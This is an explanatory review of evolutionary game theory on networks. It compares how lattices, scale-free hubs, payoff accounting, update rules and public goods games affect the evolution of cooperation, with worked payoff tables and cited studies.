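A large well-mixed population settles at 40% cooperators with these payoffs. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice raised cooperation a little when the cost was low and reduced it when the cost was medium or high. In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lattice helps cooperators.

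The cause is the shape of the clusters. In Nowak and May's game, a lone cooperator or a thin line of them earns too little to survive, so the remaining cooperators form compact blocks where they mostly help each other. In the snowdrift game, cooperators can do well in thin lines. An example is a long line of cooperators, one player wide, on a lattice with eight neighbours and the payoffs above.

| Position | Cooperator in the line | Defector beside that position |
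|---|---|---|
| End of the line | 3.8 | 1.6 just beyond the end |
| Middle of the line | 4.4 | 4.8 alongside |

A line of cooperators tends to grow at its ends, but defectors replace cooperators along its sides. Cooperators in such a line have few cooperating neighbours, while many defectors border the line and profit from it.

Roca and colleagues describe the same process in terms of averages. Cooperation stops spreading when the share of cooperators around a typical player reaches the well-mixed value, 40% in this example. Clustering makes this local share higher than the overall share, so cooperators end up as less than 40% of the population.

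This result depends on the update rule. Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, under which a player compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli had used unconditional imitation in the closely related hawk-dove game and found that a lattice increased cooperation instead of reducing it. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results and traced the difference to the fronts between cooperators and defectors. With the payoffs above, a cooperator at a straight front earns 6.2 and a defector earns 4.8. Unconditional imitation lets such fronts advance evenly, while random copying breaks them up.

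### How simulations compare networks

When a simulation compares networks, their ranking can depend on any of the choices made in designing it. Iyer and Killingback compared networks that differed in degree, clustering and whether well-connected players were linked to one another. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, used Nowak and May's game to compare their lattice with a random regular network of the same degree.

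| Choice | Roca and colleagues | Iyer and Killingback | Segovia-Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Networks | Lattices and random regular networks, k = 4, 6, 8 | Random regular, exponential and scale-free | Lattice and random regular network, k = 8 |
| Cooperators at the start | Usually 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Update rule | Five rules | Pairwise comparison, δ = 1 | Unconditional imitation |
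| Payoff | Sum over all neighbours | One game with a random neighbour | Sum over all neighbours |
| Running time | 10,000 steps | 10,000 generations | 100 steps |
| Runs per setting | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Measure | Final share of cooperators | Long-run share, averaged over all c/b from 0 to 1 | Share of cooperators at the last step |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Roca and colleagues found that lattices substantially increased cooperation only when the update rule was unconditional imitation. Under the other rules, the benefit almost disappeared when they considered the whole range of payoffs. Lattices helped more reliably in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner cooperates and worst if the partner does not.

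Lattices and random regular networks gave similar results when each node had four neighbours, but the difference was large with six or eight, where lattices contain many triangles. This explains why two earlier groups disagreed about whether clustering matters, since one used lattices with four neighbours and the other used lattices with eight.

Iyer and Killingback raised the clustering of scale-free networks from 0 to 0.5, and their index of cooperation hardly changed in any of three games. They suggest that more links inside tight groups leave fewer links between groups, so cooperation spreads less easily. Szabó and Fáth conjecture that on regular networks at very low noise, triangles help cooperation only if they overlap in a chain across the whole network. Both ideas could explain why the clustering coefficient, an average over players, predicts so little about cooperation.

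In the same simulations, cooperation fell as the average degree rose and was higher when well-connected players were linked to one another. Random regular networks had the highest index and scale-free networks the lowest. That ranking is sensitive to how a model counts payoffs, because summing them over all neighbours gives hubs far more weight.

On a regular network, averaging payoffs instead of adding them up only changes the effective noise. With k = 4, a sum at K = 0.1 is equivalent to an average at K = 0.025. Iyer and Killingback took payoffs from a single game, and cooperators took over when b/c exceeded about k − 1, which is 3 for k = 4. Hauert and Szabó used the same copying formula and degree but weighted payoffs about forty times as heavily, and their threshold was 47.

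Even the threshold of 3 is puzzling, because pairwise comparison shouldn't favour cooperation when the two competitors also play each other. If each competitor instead earns its payoff from a neighbour other than its rival, the pair approximation implies that the cooperator's partner is more likely to cooperate than the defector's, by 1/(k − 1). Cooperation then spreads when b/(k − 1) exceeds c. The simulations show this threshold, although the published model allows the competitors to play each other. The result may therefore depend on a detail of the implementation.

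Hauert (2002) concluded in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* that lattices often promote cooperation, including in a small but important part of the prisoner's dilemma. The simulations ran for 48 steps on a lattice of 51 × 51 players. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle, especially in the stag hunt, where clusters of cooperators can take a long time to fill the lattice.

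Segovia-Martin's runs were also short, though unconditional imitation settles much faster than random rules. On the random regular network, cooperators made up about 92% of players at T = 1.10, 19% at T = 1.45 and roughly 0.1% from T = 1.55 to 1.95. On the lattice, they made up 43% at T = 1.60, 21% at T = 1.65 and 0.02% at T = 1.67. The lattice therefore supports far more cooperation until T reaches 5/3. Beyond that, the random network has slightly more cooperators, but cooperation has almost vanished on both.

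The clusters that survive at high T also differ. On the lattice they are rectangles of at least 3 × 3, or nine players. A share of 0.02% is an average of about two players in 10,000, so at most a quarter of the runs can have ended with such a block. On the random network most surviving clusters are stars, in which a hub with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8 and all eight copy it.

Segovia-Martin interprets the drop just below 5/3 as unfinished growth, since 3 × 3 blocks can still expand there but other shapes have stalled. In the same range, Szabó and Fáth describe a permanent balance between advancing cooperators and advancing defectors. Simulations longer than 100 steps could distinguish these explanations, which a snapshot at that point cannot do.

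Roca and colleagues started their stag hunt simulations with 33%, 50% or 67% cooperators. Under the replicator rule, the starting share changed the payoffs at which cooperation won. Under unconditional imitation it did not, because any of these mixes contains a few small blocks of cooperators that can grow.

Weak-selection theory calculates how often a single cooperator takes over, whereas lattice simulations usually start with half the population cooperating and report the final share of cooperators. On Nowak and May's lattice at T = 1.6, the final share is 43%, but a lone cooperator disappears at once. So whether this lattice supports cooperation depends on the measure used.

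### When simulation is the only option

No efficient algorithm is known for the general problem at arbitrary selection strength. A population of only 100 players has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible arrangements of strategies. Wang and colleagues note that exact solutions are feasible only on special structures such as stars.

Approximations can be badly wrong in this regime. For the four-neighbour lattice at very low noise, pair approximation gives a critical temptation of 2, while simulations give 1. Approximations that track larger groups of players are more accurate. At K = 0.4, one based on blocks of nine players gives 1.066, close to the simulated 1.073, but it still doesn't reproduce exactly how cooperators die out.

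Exact calculation works when selection is weak, but it is not always obvious whether selection is weak enough. Wang and colleagues simulated death-birth updating on a 100 × 100 lattice with T = 1.7. At a selection strength of δ = 0.01, one strategy soon took over, much as it would by chance. At δ = 0.1, the two strategies coexisted in a lasting pattern, which theories based on takeover probabilities do not describe.

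Exact weak-selection calculations are also limited by population size. The largest in the literature have about 5,000 players, and a population of that size has about 12.5 million coalescence times to calculate. A personal laptop runs out of memory at populations in the thousands, but it can simulate a 400 × 400 lattice, or 160,000 players.

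## Networks with hubs

A hub is a player with far more neighbours than most. Scale-free networks have the largest hubs, and in simulations that Santos and Pacheco published in 2005, cooperators came to dominate these networks over the whole range of payoffs tested. In weak-selection theory, however, unequal degrees usually raise the critical ratio for the same average degree, so a lone cooperator does worse on a scale-free network than on a lattice. The simulations and the theory differ in how they count payoffs, how many cooperators they start with and how strongly payoffs affect copying.

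### Simulations on scale-free networks

*Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) covers three games with one payoff scheme. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (between 0 and 2) and the cooperator earns S (between −1 and 1). The donation game lies on the line S = 1 − T, where b/c = T/(T − 1), so T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 give b/c = 6.

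Each simulation had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, and half of them cooperated at the start. In every generation, players played all their neighbours and added up the payoffs. Then every player followed the replicator rule from the snowdrift simulations and copied a better-earning neighbour with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (larger degree of the two × payoff range of one game)

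After 10,000 generations, Santos and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over 1,000 more, using ten runs on each of ten networks.

| Network | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Complete | Cooperators die out in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Mildly unequal degrees | Cooperators survive in part of the prisoner's dilemma |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | Cooperators dominate the snowdrift game and survive in more of the prisoner's dilemma |
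| Scale-free, as grown | Defectors die out in the whole snowdrift game, and cooperators survive at lower values of S in the prisoner's dilemma |

The standard method of building these networks adds players one by one. When players have four neighbours on average, half have only two, about one in 70 have at least 20, and the largest hub has around 200. Shuffling the links keeps each player's number of neighbours the same but breaks up the links among the oldest and largest hubs. Cooperation was lower after shuffling, so it depends on the links between hubs as well as on the hubs' size.

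A negative S remained a strong obstacle to cooperation even on these networks. Hubs therefore help cooperation less in the donation game, where S is always negative, than in the game with S = 0 that Nowak and May made popular.

*Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* found that cooperation also increased smoothly as networks went from nearly equal degrees to scale-free. But *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) found that cooperation did best when degrees were moderately unequal, although large networks needed some minimum level of inequality.

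### Why a cooperating hub lasts

Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, T = 1.5 and S = 0. A typical neighbour has few links and earned a payoff of 2. The table shows the result of the copying rule above for a neighbour that compares itself with the hub.

| Hub | Share of its neighbours who cooperate | Hub's payoff | Chance that the neighbour copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 50% | 50 | 32% |
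| Cooperates | 90% | 90 | 59% |
| Defects | 50% | 75 | 49% |
| Defects | 10% | 15 | 9% |

At first the defecting hub earns more than the cooperating hub and spreads its strategy faster. As its neighbours become defectors, however, it has fewer cooperators to exploit and its income falls sharply, while the cooperating hub gains income with every neighbour that copies it.

The cooperating hub in the second row could switch to defection only by copying another large hub. The defecting hub in the last row can be converted by any cooperating hub it is linked to. If the cooperating hub earns 90, the defector copies it in half of their comparisons. The defector compares itself with a given neighbour about once every 100 generations, so the switch takes around 200 generations on average, a small part of a 10,000-generation run.

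Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation in such simulations is most frequent among players with many links. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021), however, found that scale-free networks helped cooperation only within a narrow range of payoffs, and that the outcome depended on which hubs cooperated as well as how many hubs there were. At some payoffs, direct links between hubs made cooperation more fragile, contrary to what Santos and colleagues had found.

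The mechanism also requires players to copy those who earn more. When players in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) gave some weight to conformity as well, the advantage of hubs became fragile.

### Adding payoffs up or averaging them

A hub with 100 neighbours can earn 90 only if the model adds up its payoffs. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) kept the networks and the copying rule the same and changed only whether payoffs were summed or averaged. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when payoffs were summed, but averaging made this support much weaker, and for some games scale-free networks did worse than lattices.

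A star with one hub and four leaves shows why. The table uses the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Each cell gives the hub's payoff, then each leaf's. In the last two rows, cooperators pay c only once, however many neighbours they have.

| How payoffs work | All cooperate | Only the leaves cooperate | Only the hub cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, c paid for each neighbour | 8 and 2 | 12 and −1 | −4 and 3 |
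| Averaged over neighbours | 2 and 2 | 3 and −1 | −1 and 3 |
| c paid once, each neighbour gets b | 11 and 2 | 12 and −1 | −1 and 3 |
| c paid once, neighbours share b | 11 and −0.25 | 12 and −1 | −1 and 0.75 |

When payoffs are averaged, a cooperating leaf lowers its own payoff by 1 but raises the hub's by only 0.75, because the hub averages over four games. A cooperating hub lowers its own payoff by 0.25 for each leaf and raises that leaf's payoff by 3. Maciejewski and colleagues describe the hub and leaves as playing different games. Most of the population are leaves, whose game is less favorable to cooperation.

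Averaging also prevents a cooperating hub from outearning a defecting leaf, because the hub earns at most b − c while the leaf earns b. A defecting hub also earns more than a cooperating leaf, so the defector earns more wherever a cooperator and a defector meet on the star. With summed payoffs, a cooperating hub with 100 leaves, half of them cooperators, earns 150 − 100 = 50, while each defecting leaf earns 3.

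Summing payoffs can lose its effect if links are costly. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted a fixed amount h from both players' payoffs in every game to represent the cost of maintaining the link. This changes nothing on a network where everyone has the same degree, because the total subtracted is the same for everyone, but on a scale-free network the total is largest for hubs.

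Masuda simulated 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average and S = 0, starting with half of them cooperating. When h was below 0.24, hubs earned more than other players and scale-free networks increased cooperation. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than random regular networks only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1. At h = 1, this advantage was gone, and hubs earned less than their neighbours and copied them. The donation game has a deduction similar to h, since a cooperator loses c on every link. A cooperating hub's total payoff is positive only if more than a fraction c/b of its neighbours cooperate.

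### Paying once or for every partner

Some kinds of help cost the giver more with each recipient, while others have a fixed cost. Cleaning a park takes the same effort however many neighbours use it, and each of them can enjoy the whole benefit. Donating a fixed amount of blood also has a fixed cost, but the recipients have to share the blood. These differences only rescale the benefit b and the cost c on a regular network, but McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) showed in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* that they change the outcome on an unequal one.

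They derived a weak-selection condition that covers all these cases. Under pairwise comparison, the condition is that cooperators earn more than the defectors they are linked to, averaged over the arrangements that chance alone produces. For a star with n leaves and one cooperator placed at random, this gives the following critical ratios when payoffs are summed.

- c paid for each neighbour: (n + 1)(3n − 1)/(n² − 6n + 1)
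- c paid once, each neighbour gets b: 2(3n − 1)/(n² − 6n + 1)
- c paid once, neighbours share b: 2n(3n − 1)/[(n + 1)(n² − 4n + 1)]

| Leaves | c for each neighbour | c once, each gets b | c once, b shared | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never | Never | 17.6 | Never |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 0.86 | Never |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Never |

Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation on a regular network, but here it can because of the hub. Whether any benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough depends only on how the benefits reach others, which is why the second and third columns both show "Never" for the same stars. How cooperators incur costs changes only the threshold.

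A ratio below 1 in the column for shared benefits means that selection favours an act whose total cost exceeds its total benefit. The gains go to the hub. In the star with four leaves and b = 3, universal cooperation with shared benefits gives the hub 11 and each leaf −0.25, so the leaves do worse than if everybody defected.

McAvoy and colleagues found the same in a "rich club", where a small core of players link to everyone and the many others link only to the core. With a core of six and a very large periphery, cooperation requires b/c above 23 under pairwise comparison if cooperators lose c for each neighbour. If they lose c only once, the threshold approaches 0.

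The update rule still matters. Under death-birth updating, the star never favours cooperation in any of these versions, because competing leaves have all received the same help from the hub. In a rich club with a large periphery, death-birth updating gives a positive threshold only when each cooperator bears a single cost and its neighbours share the benefit. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, an early reply to Santos and Pacheco, had already found that the results on scale-free networks depended strongly on the dynamics.

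### Half the population or one cooperator

A hub can build up a cooperating neighbourhood only if some hub cooperates to begin with. If half the population cooperates at the start, the chance that the ten largest hubs all defect is 1 in 1,024. A lone cooperator placed at random usually has two or three neighbours. Even on a hub with 100 neighbours, it earns 0 when S = 0 and loses 100c in the donation game with summed payoffs.

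Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, tracked how the share of cooperators changes over the whole population when every pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. On networks with equal degrees, cooperators and defectors tended to coexist. On networks with very unequal degrees, the population behaved as if playing a coordination game, in which a strategy takes over once it is common enough. A population that starts with 50% cooperators can be above the threshold for cooperation to take over, while one that starts with a single cooperator is below it and can reach it only by chance.

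The effect of selection strength is harder to separate from that of summing or averaging payoffs, because selection that is weak for most players can be strong for a hub when payoffs are summed. At δ = 0.01, a cooperating hub with 100 cooperating neighbours earns 200 when b = 3 and c = 1, which raises its fitness from 1 to 3. With averaged payoffs, its fitness would be 1.02. The star calculations above show that hubs can help cooperation even when selection is weak and cooperation starts from a single player. Under death-birth updating, though, Li and colleagues' approximation puts the threshold for summed payoffs at about the average degree, so hubs bring no clear gain.

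Random changes of strategy also weaken the effect of hubs. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), selection could favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on very unequal networks when such changes were rare, whether selection was weak or strong, but never when they were frequent.

Maciejewski and colleagues considered mutations that arise when a player makes a mistake in copying. In a large star of cooperators with summed payoffs and strong enough selection, a leaf that compares its payoff with the hub's almost always copies the hub. In a star of defectors, where everyone earns 0, a player copies only half the time. Copying mistakes are therefore about twice as common among cooperators, which gives defectors about twice as many chances to invade. Even when mutations are rare, comparing the two fixation probabilities is then not enough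 to tell which strategy is more common in the long run.

### Hubs that rarely change strategy

Some later work keeps the lone cooperator, weak selection and averaged payoffs but changes how often hubs reconsider their strategies. *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) used death-birth updating on networks of about 100 players with six neighbours on average, and ran ten million simulations per setting at δ = 0.01. Consistent with the reversal mentioned earlier, scale-free networks went from the highest threshold to the lowest when update rates were inversely proportional to degree.

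Meng and colleagues explain the reversal with two stars joined at their hubs. Cooperation usually takes over by spreading first to one hub, then to its leaves, then to the other hub and finally to that hub's leaves. This can fail if the first hub copies a defecting leaf before its leaves have copied the hub. Suppose each hub has ten leaves and therefore 11 neighbours. With equal update rates, a given leaf is equally likely to update before or after the hub. With rates inversely proportional to degree, the leaf updates first 11 times out of 12.

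Their formula extends the coalescence method to unequal rates. For this pair of stars it gives the following thresholds.

| How often a hub updates, compared with a leaf | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| 11 times as often | 8.2 |
| Equally often | 2.7 |
| One-eleventh as often | 1.3 |

In the earlier pair approximation, a cooperator competing for a vacant place has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival when everyone updates equally often. This surplus rises above one when hubs update slowly and falls below one when they update quickly. On large unequal networks, the threshold falls below the average degree if, in every linked pair, the player with more neighbours updates less often. On lattices and random regular networks, the distribution of update rates hardly affected the threshold. When Meng and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best rates, it slowed down the hubs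 and sped up players with few neighbours.

The rule also lowered the threshold on contact networks recorded in an office building and a high school, although the researchers assigned the update rates. If well-connected people reconsider more often because they see more alternatives, the same theory predicts that hubs make cooperation harder. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023) found that unequal degrees favour cooperation when links are active only at certain times.

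### Ties that are weaker between hubs

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, kept update rates equal but made the strength of each tie inversely proportional to the product of the two players' degrees. A tie between two players with two neighbours each is then 2,500 times as strong as one between two hubs with 100 neighbours each. As in the weighted networks discussed earlier, a tie's strength affects both playing and copying.

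The idea came from an approximation for death-birth updating with averaged payoffs:

(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(Np̄ − 2η)

Here p̄ is again the average chance of being picked back, as in the 1/p̄ rule, and η measures how unequal the players' total tie strengths are. When all players have the same degree k, p̄ is 1/k and η is 1, which gives the exact condition for regular networks. Strengthening ties between players who have few other partners raises p̄, which lowers the threshold. The approximation was usually within 5% of the exact value for networks of up to 100 players, but it was less reliable for networks of about ten. In simulations, it was off by about 10% on some networks with extremely unequal ties.

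On four networks of 100 players averaging about four neighbours each, the threshold was higher on networks with more unequal degrees when all ties were equally strong. With the new weights the order reversed, and the scale-free network did better than the random regular one. The weights make no difference on a regular network because all its ties stay equal.

Wang, Yi and colleagues then applied the approximation to nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players. The share of networks on which a large enough benefit favours cooperation rose from 79% to 87%. The threshold also fell on all 13 real networks, which included friendship, email and collaboration networks. In a well-known network of 34 karate club members, it fell from 7.35 to 3.68. The formula would give 5.8 if every member had the network's average of about 4.5 neighbours, so unequal degrees made cooperation harder without the weights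 and easier with them.

The gain can be modest. For the two joined stars with ten leaves each, these weights lower the exact threshold from 2.67 to 2.27, while slow hubs lower it to 1.28. Wang, Yi and colleagues chose both the weights and the update rates rather than measuring them. A real network in which the hubs are each other's closest contacts would have the opposite pattern of weights.

Tie strengths can even lead birth-death updating to favour cooperation, which it never does when every player's links have the same total weight. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that suitable weights can bring the threshold as close to 1 as desired under weak selection with averaged payoffs. This holds for any network of at least six players that contains a path visiting each player exactly once.

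The smallest example is six players in a line, divided into two groups of three. In each group, one player often passes its strategy to the others but rarely adopts theirs, so the group soon shares that player's strategy. A group of cooperators who earn close to b − c then competes with a group of defectors who earn close to 0. With five players in a line, the threshold cannot go below 7.

Getting close to 1 requires some ties to be vastly stronger than others. Nearly every replacement then happens between players who already have the same strategy, so a takeover can be very slow.

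## Public goods games played among neighbours

Many goods benefit a whole group. A village well serves every household near it, and the microbes in a colony share the enzymes that some of them release. When a public goods game is played on a network, each player usually hosts one game for a group made up of itself and all its neighbours. A player with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. In the standard version, a cooperator contributes an amount c to each of these groups.

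On a square lattice with four neighbours, each group has five members. A cooperator contributes 5c in total, and each unit it contributes to a group returns r/5 to every member of that group. The table tracks these contributions and returns.

| Who receives it | Players | Groups shared with the cooperator | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator itself | 1 | 5 | rc |
| Its neighbours | 4 | 2 | 0.4rc |
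| Players diagonally across | 4 | 2 | 0.4rc |
| Players two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 0.2rc |

Of the 4rc that goes to others, 60% goes to players not linked to the cooperator. The cooperator gets back more than it contributes if r exceeds 5. When groups differ in size, a player breaks even when r equals the harmonic mean of its groups' sizes, and contributing is a sacrifice only when r is below the break-even value.

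A linear public goods game with three players is equivalent to a sum of pairwise donation games. Each cooperator contributes c, which is multiplied by r and shared equally, so in effect the cooperator gives rc/3 to each of the other two players at a net cost of c(1 − r/3). Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, mistakenly use this game as an example when they argue that group games do not reduce to sums of pairwise games. On a network, the sum is not over the network's links, because it includes games between players two steps apart. It also includes the part of each contribution that returns to the contributor, which can make the net cost negative. If the pot does not grow in proportion to the number of contributors, the game does not reduce to pairwise games even within one group.

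### The condition on any network

A player's average payoff over its groups is rcq, minus c if the player itself cooperates. Here q is the probability of finding a cooperator by choosing one of these groups at random and then a random member of it, who may be the player.

Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, combined this payoff with the coalescence times used for pairwise games. Under weak selection and pairwise comparison, a lone cooperator in a random place takes over with a probability above 1/N when

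r > r* = τ/Υ

Both terms are averages over pairs of linked players, who are each other's rivals under this rule.

- τ is the expected time during which the two rivals have different strategies, so that one pays and the other does not.
- Υ is the extra time during which the members of a player's groups, itself included, share that player's strategy rather than its rival's.

A cooperator gains rΥ in extra help and loses τ in extra costs. Under death-birth updating, the averages run over players two steps apart, because those players compete for the same vacant place. Once a computer has solved the equations for the coalescence times, the remaining calculation requires only addition.

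On a large network where everyone has the same degree, r* depends only on the group size n = k + 1 and, under death-birth, on the clustering C:

death-birth: r* = n²/[n + 2 + (n − 2)C]

pairwise comparison and birth-death: r* = n

Under the last two rules, selection therefore favours contributing only when a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in. Under death-birth, r* is always below n, so selection can also favour contributions that return less.

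Clustering matters under death-birth updating because a player's payoff depends on players up to two steps away. Rivals are also two steps apart, so comparing their payoffs involves walks of up to four steps. The coalescence time over four steps depends on how often a three-step walk returns to its start, which it can do only around a triangle. Under pairwise comparison, rivals are neighbours, so the longest walk has three steps and triangles have no effect. The longest walk also has three steps in the donation game under death-birth updating, so triangles have no effect there either.

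| Large regular network | Group size n | Clustering | r* under death-birth | r*/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Ring, 4 neighbours | 5 | 0.50 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 9 | 0.43 | 5.79 | 0.64 |
| Random regular, 8 neighbours | 9 | 0 | 7.36 | 0.82 |
| Ring, 100 neighbours | 101 | 0.74 | 57.8 | 0.57 |
| Random regular, 100 neighbours | 101 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.98 |

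Playing in the neighbours' groups makes cooperation harder. When Peña and colleagues gave each player a payoff only from the group it hosts, their condition for linear games in a large population became r > n/2. For groups of five, this lowers the threshold from 3.57 to 2.5. The additional groups carry a cooperator's contributions to players two steps away, who are its competitors under death-birth updating.

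### Stars

Under death-birth updating on a star, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, but it does in the public goods game when r exceeds 4.

1. As in the donation game, payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete for its place.
2. Each leaf plays in two groups, the hub's and its own, which has two members.
3. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pot, and the same amount from whatever the hub paid into their own groups.
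4. A cooperating leaf also receives half of the return on its own contribution to its own group, which is rc/2, and it pays 2c. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf when r/2 > 2.

The threshold is 4 for any number of leaves, but under pairwise comparison it is 4.64 with nine leaves and approaches 4 as the star grows.

Wang and Su describe stars as particularly favourable to cooperation, partly because selection favours contributing on a star once r exceeds 4, compared with 5.79 on the lattice with eight neighbours. The ranking reverses when these thresholds are measured against the break-even point, the r at which a player gets back exactly what it contributes. A leaf in a star with nine leaves breaks even at r = 3.33, and this figure rises towards 4 as leaves are added, so selection favours contributing on a star only when a leaf already profits from it. On the lattice the break-even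 point is 9, so selection favours players who give up payoff for others when r is between 5.79 and 9.

When two stars with many leaves are joined at their hubs, selection can favour cooperators that get back less than they contribute. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation once the multiplication factor exceeds 1.82, but a leaf breaks even on its own contributions only at about 4 and a hub at about 2.

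| Network with many leaves | r* under pairwise comparison | r* under death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs | 2.67 | 1.82 |
| Many stars, all hubs linked | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ceiling fan (one star, leaves linked in pairs) | 5.25 | 3.38 |

As in the donation game, linked hubs let a whole star of cooperators compete with a whole star of defectors. If payoffs are summed instead of averaged, the death-birth threshold for two joined stars falls towards 1 as the stars grow, and 1 is the point above which a contribution creates value. The threshold is 1.5 with ten leaves per star and 1.07 with a hundred. In the ceiling fan, triangles again lower the threshold under death-birth updating but not under pairwise comparison.

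### Random, small and recorded networks

Wang and Su then varied one property at a time in random networks of 100 players. The threshold rose with the number of links. It also rose when they rewired a clustered ring, which destroyed its triangles, but this rise was clear only under death-birth updating. As degrees became more unequal, the threshold first fell slightly and then rose. In simulations of one network of each type, with about four neighbours per player, cooperation was easiest on the small-world network and hardest on the scale-free one.

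They also calculated r* for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under each of the three update rules, more than 98% had a threshold between 0 and 30, and only complete networks never favoured cooperation. On a complete network, every player belongs to the same groups and receives the same amount from each pot, so a defector earns c more than a cooperator even when r is so large that everyone would gain by contributing. In the donation game on the same networks, death-birth updating favoured cooperation on just under half of them, while pairwise comparison and birth-death updating never did.

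Wang and Su call this a fundamental advantage of public goods games, but the comparison with the donation game is biased towards the public goods game. With eight players, no group has more than eight members, so any r above 8 makes contributing profitable for everyone, yet a network with a threshold of 20 or 30 still counts as supporting cooperation. In the donation game, helping always lowers the helper's own payoff. Wang and Su acknowledge that the public goods game may not be a dilemma when r exceeds the group size, but they argue that players who imitate one another can fail to adopt even a profitable act unless the network separates them into different groups.

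The same doubt applies to the recorded networks. On four of them, the threshold r* was between 1.4 and 2.3 times the average number of neighbours, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs were summed. One of the four is the alliance network of 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, where the lowest threshold is about 13 and the average group has about 8 members. In a group of that size, a player gets back more than they contribute once r exceeds about 8.

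### One contribution for every group, or one to share among them

A hub with 100 neighbours belongs to 101 groups. If it contributes c to each, it gives 101c in total. Alternatively, each cooperator can have a fixed amount c, of money or time, to split equally among its groups. The hub then contributes c/101 to each group, and a player with two neighbours contributes c/3.

The difference is large for hubs. An example is a hub with 100 leaves, half of which cooperate, with r = 1.5, c = 1 and summed payoffs.

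| Player | Pays c into every group | Splits c among its groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| Defecting hub | 38.2 | 19.1 |
| Defecting leaf next to a cooperating hub | 1.5 | 0.4 |

When the contribution is split, the hub loses about 0.3 rather than 26 by cooperating. The cooperating hub still earns far more than the leaves, so they copy it.

Perc and colleagues review simulations from 2008 that compared the two versions of the game on networks with unequal degrees. When cooperators split a fixed contribution among their games, they could survive once r reached 0.3 times the average group size, less than half of what a lattice requires. Defectors disappeared at values of r too low for any cooperators to survive on regular networks. When cooperators contributed a fixed amount to each game, unequal degrees helped them much less.

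Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, isolated the effect of splitting a contribution across games by using a two-player public goods game played along each link. On regular networks, splitting the contribution only rescales the strength of selection. On scale-free networks of 1,000 players with r = 1.8, cooperators who contributed the full amount to every game could hardly survive once the average degree passed 10, while those who split their contribution survived at an average degree of about 40.

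They also measured whether cooperation tends to grow or shrink at each share of cooperators. When cooperators made a full contribution to each game, cooperation grew only above a critical share. When they split one contribution across their games, the critical share was below 0.6% at r = 1.25, or fewer than three players in a population of 500. Every cooperator in the calculation had at least one cooperating neighbour, so it does not show how a lone cooperator would fare.

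These results depend on the assumption that a player's neighbours form one group. Perc and colleagues give an example in which six people work in four teams and one person belongs to all four. If one records only who works with whom and then treats each person and their neighbours as a group, the four teams become six groups, one of which contains everybody. Similarly, a network with hubs has a few very large groups, although people tend to collaborate in teams of similar size.

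Studies that kept the real groups found that they affect cooperation considerably. With data on scientific articles and their authors, cooperation was higher when each article formed a group than when the groups came from the co-author network. In two populations with the same distribution of group sizes, cooperation was similar whether or not the number of groups per player was very unequal. The advantage of scale-free networks shrank once the groups were no longer defined by the links. Later work attributed part of that advantage to the overlap between groups hosted by neighbours, which share many members.

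### Does the local pattern of links matter?

Perc and colleagues concluded that joint membership in groups makes the local details of a lattice largely unimportant. They found that less noise helped cooperators in public goods games on every lattice tested, with or without triangles, whereas cooperators in pairwise games at very low noise need overlapping triangles to survive. *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (Perc, 2011) also found the same overall pattern on square lattices, triangular lattices and random regular networks when players received unequal shares of the pot.

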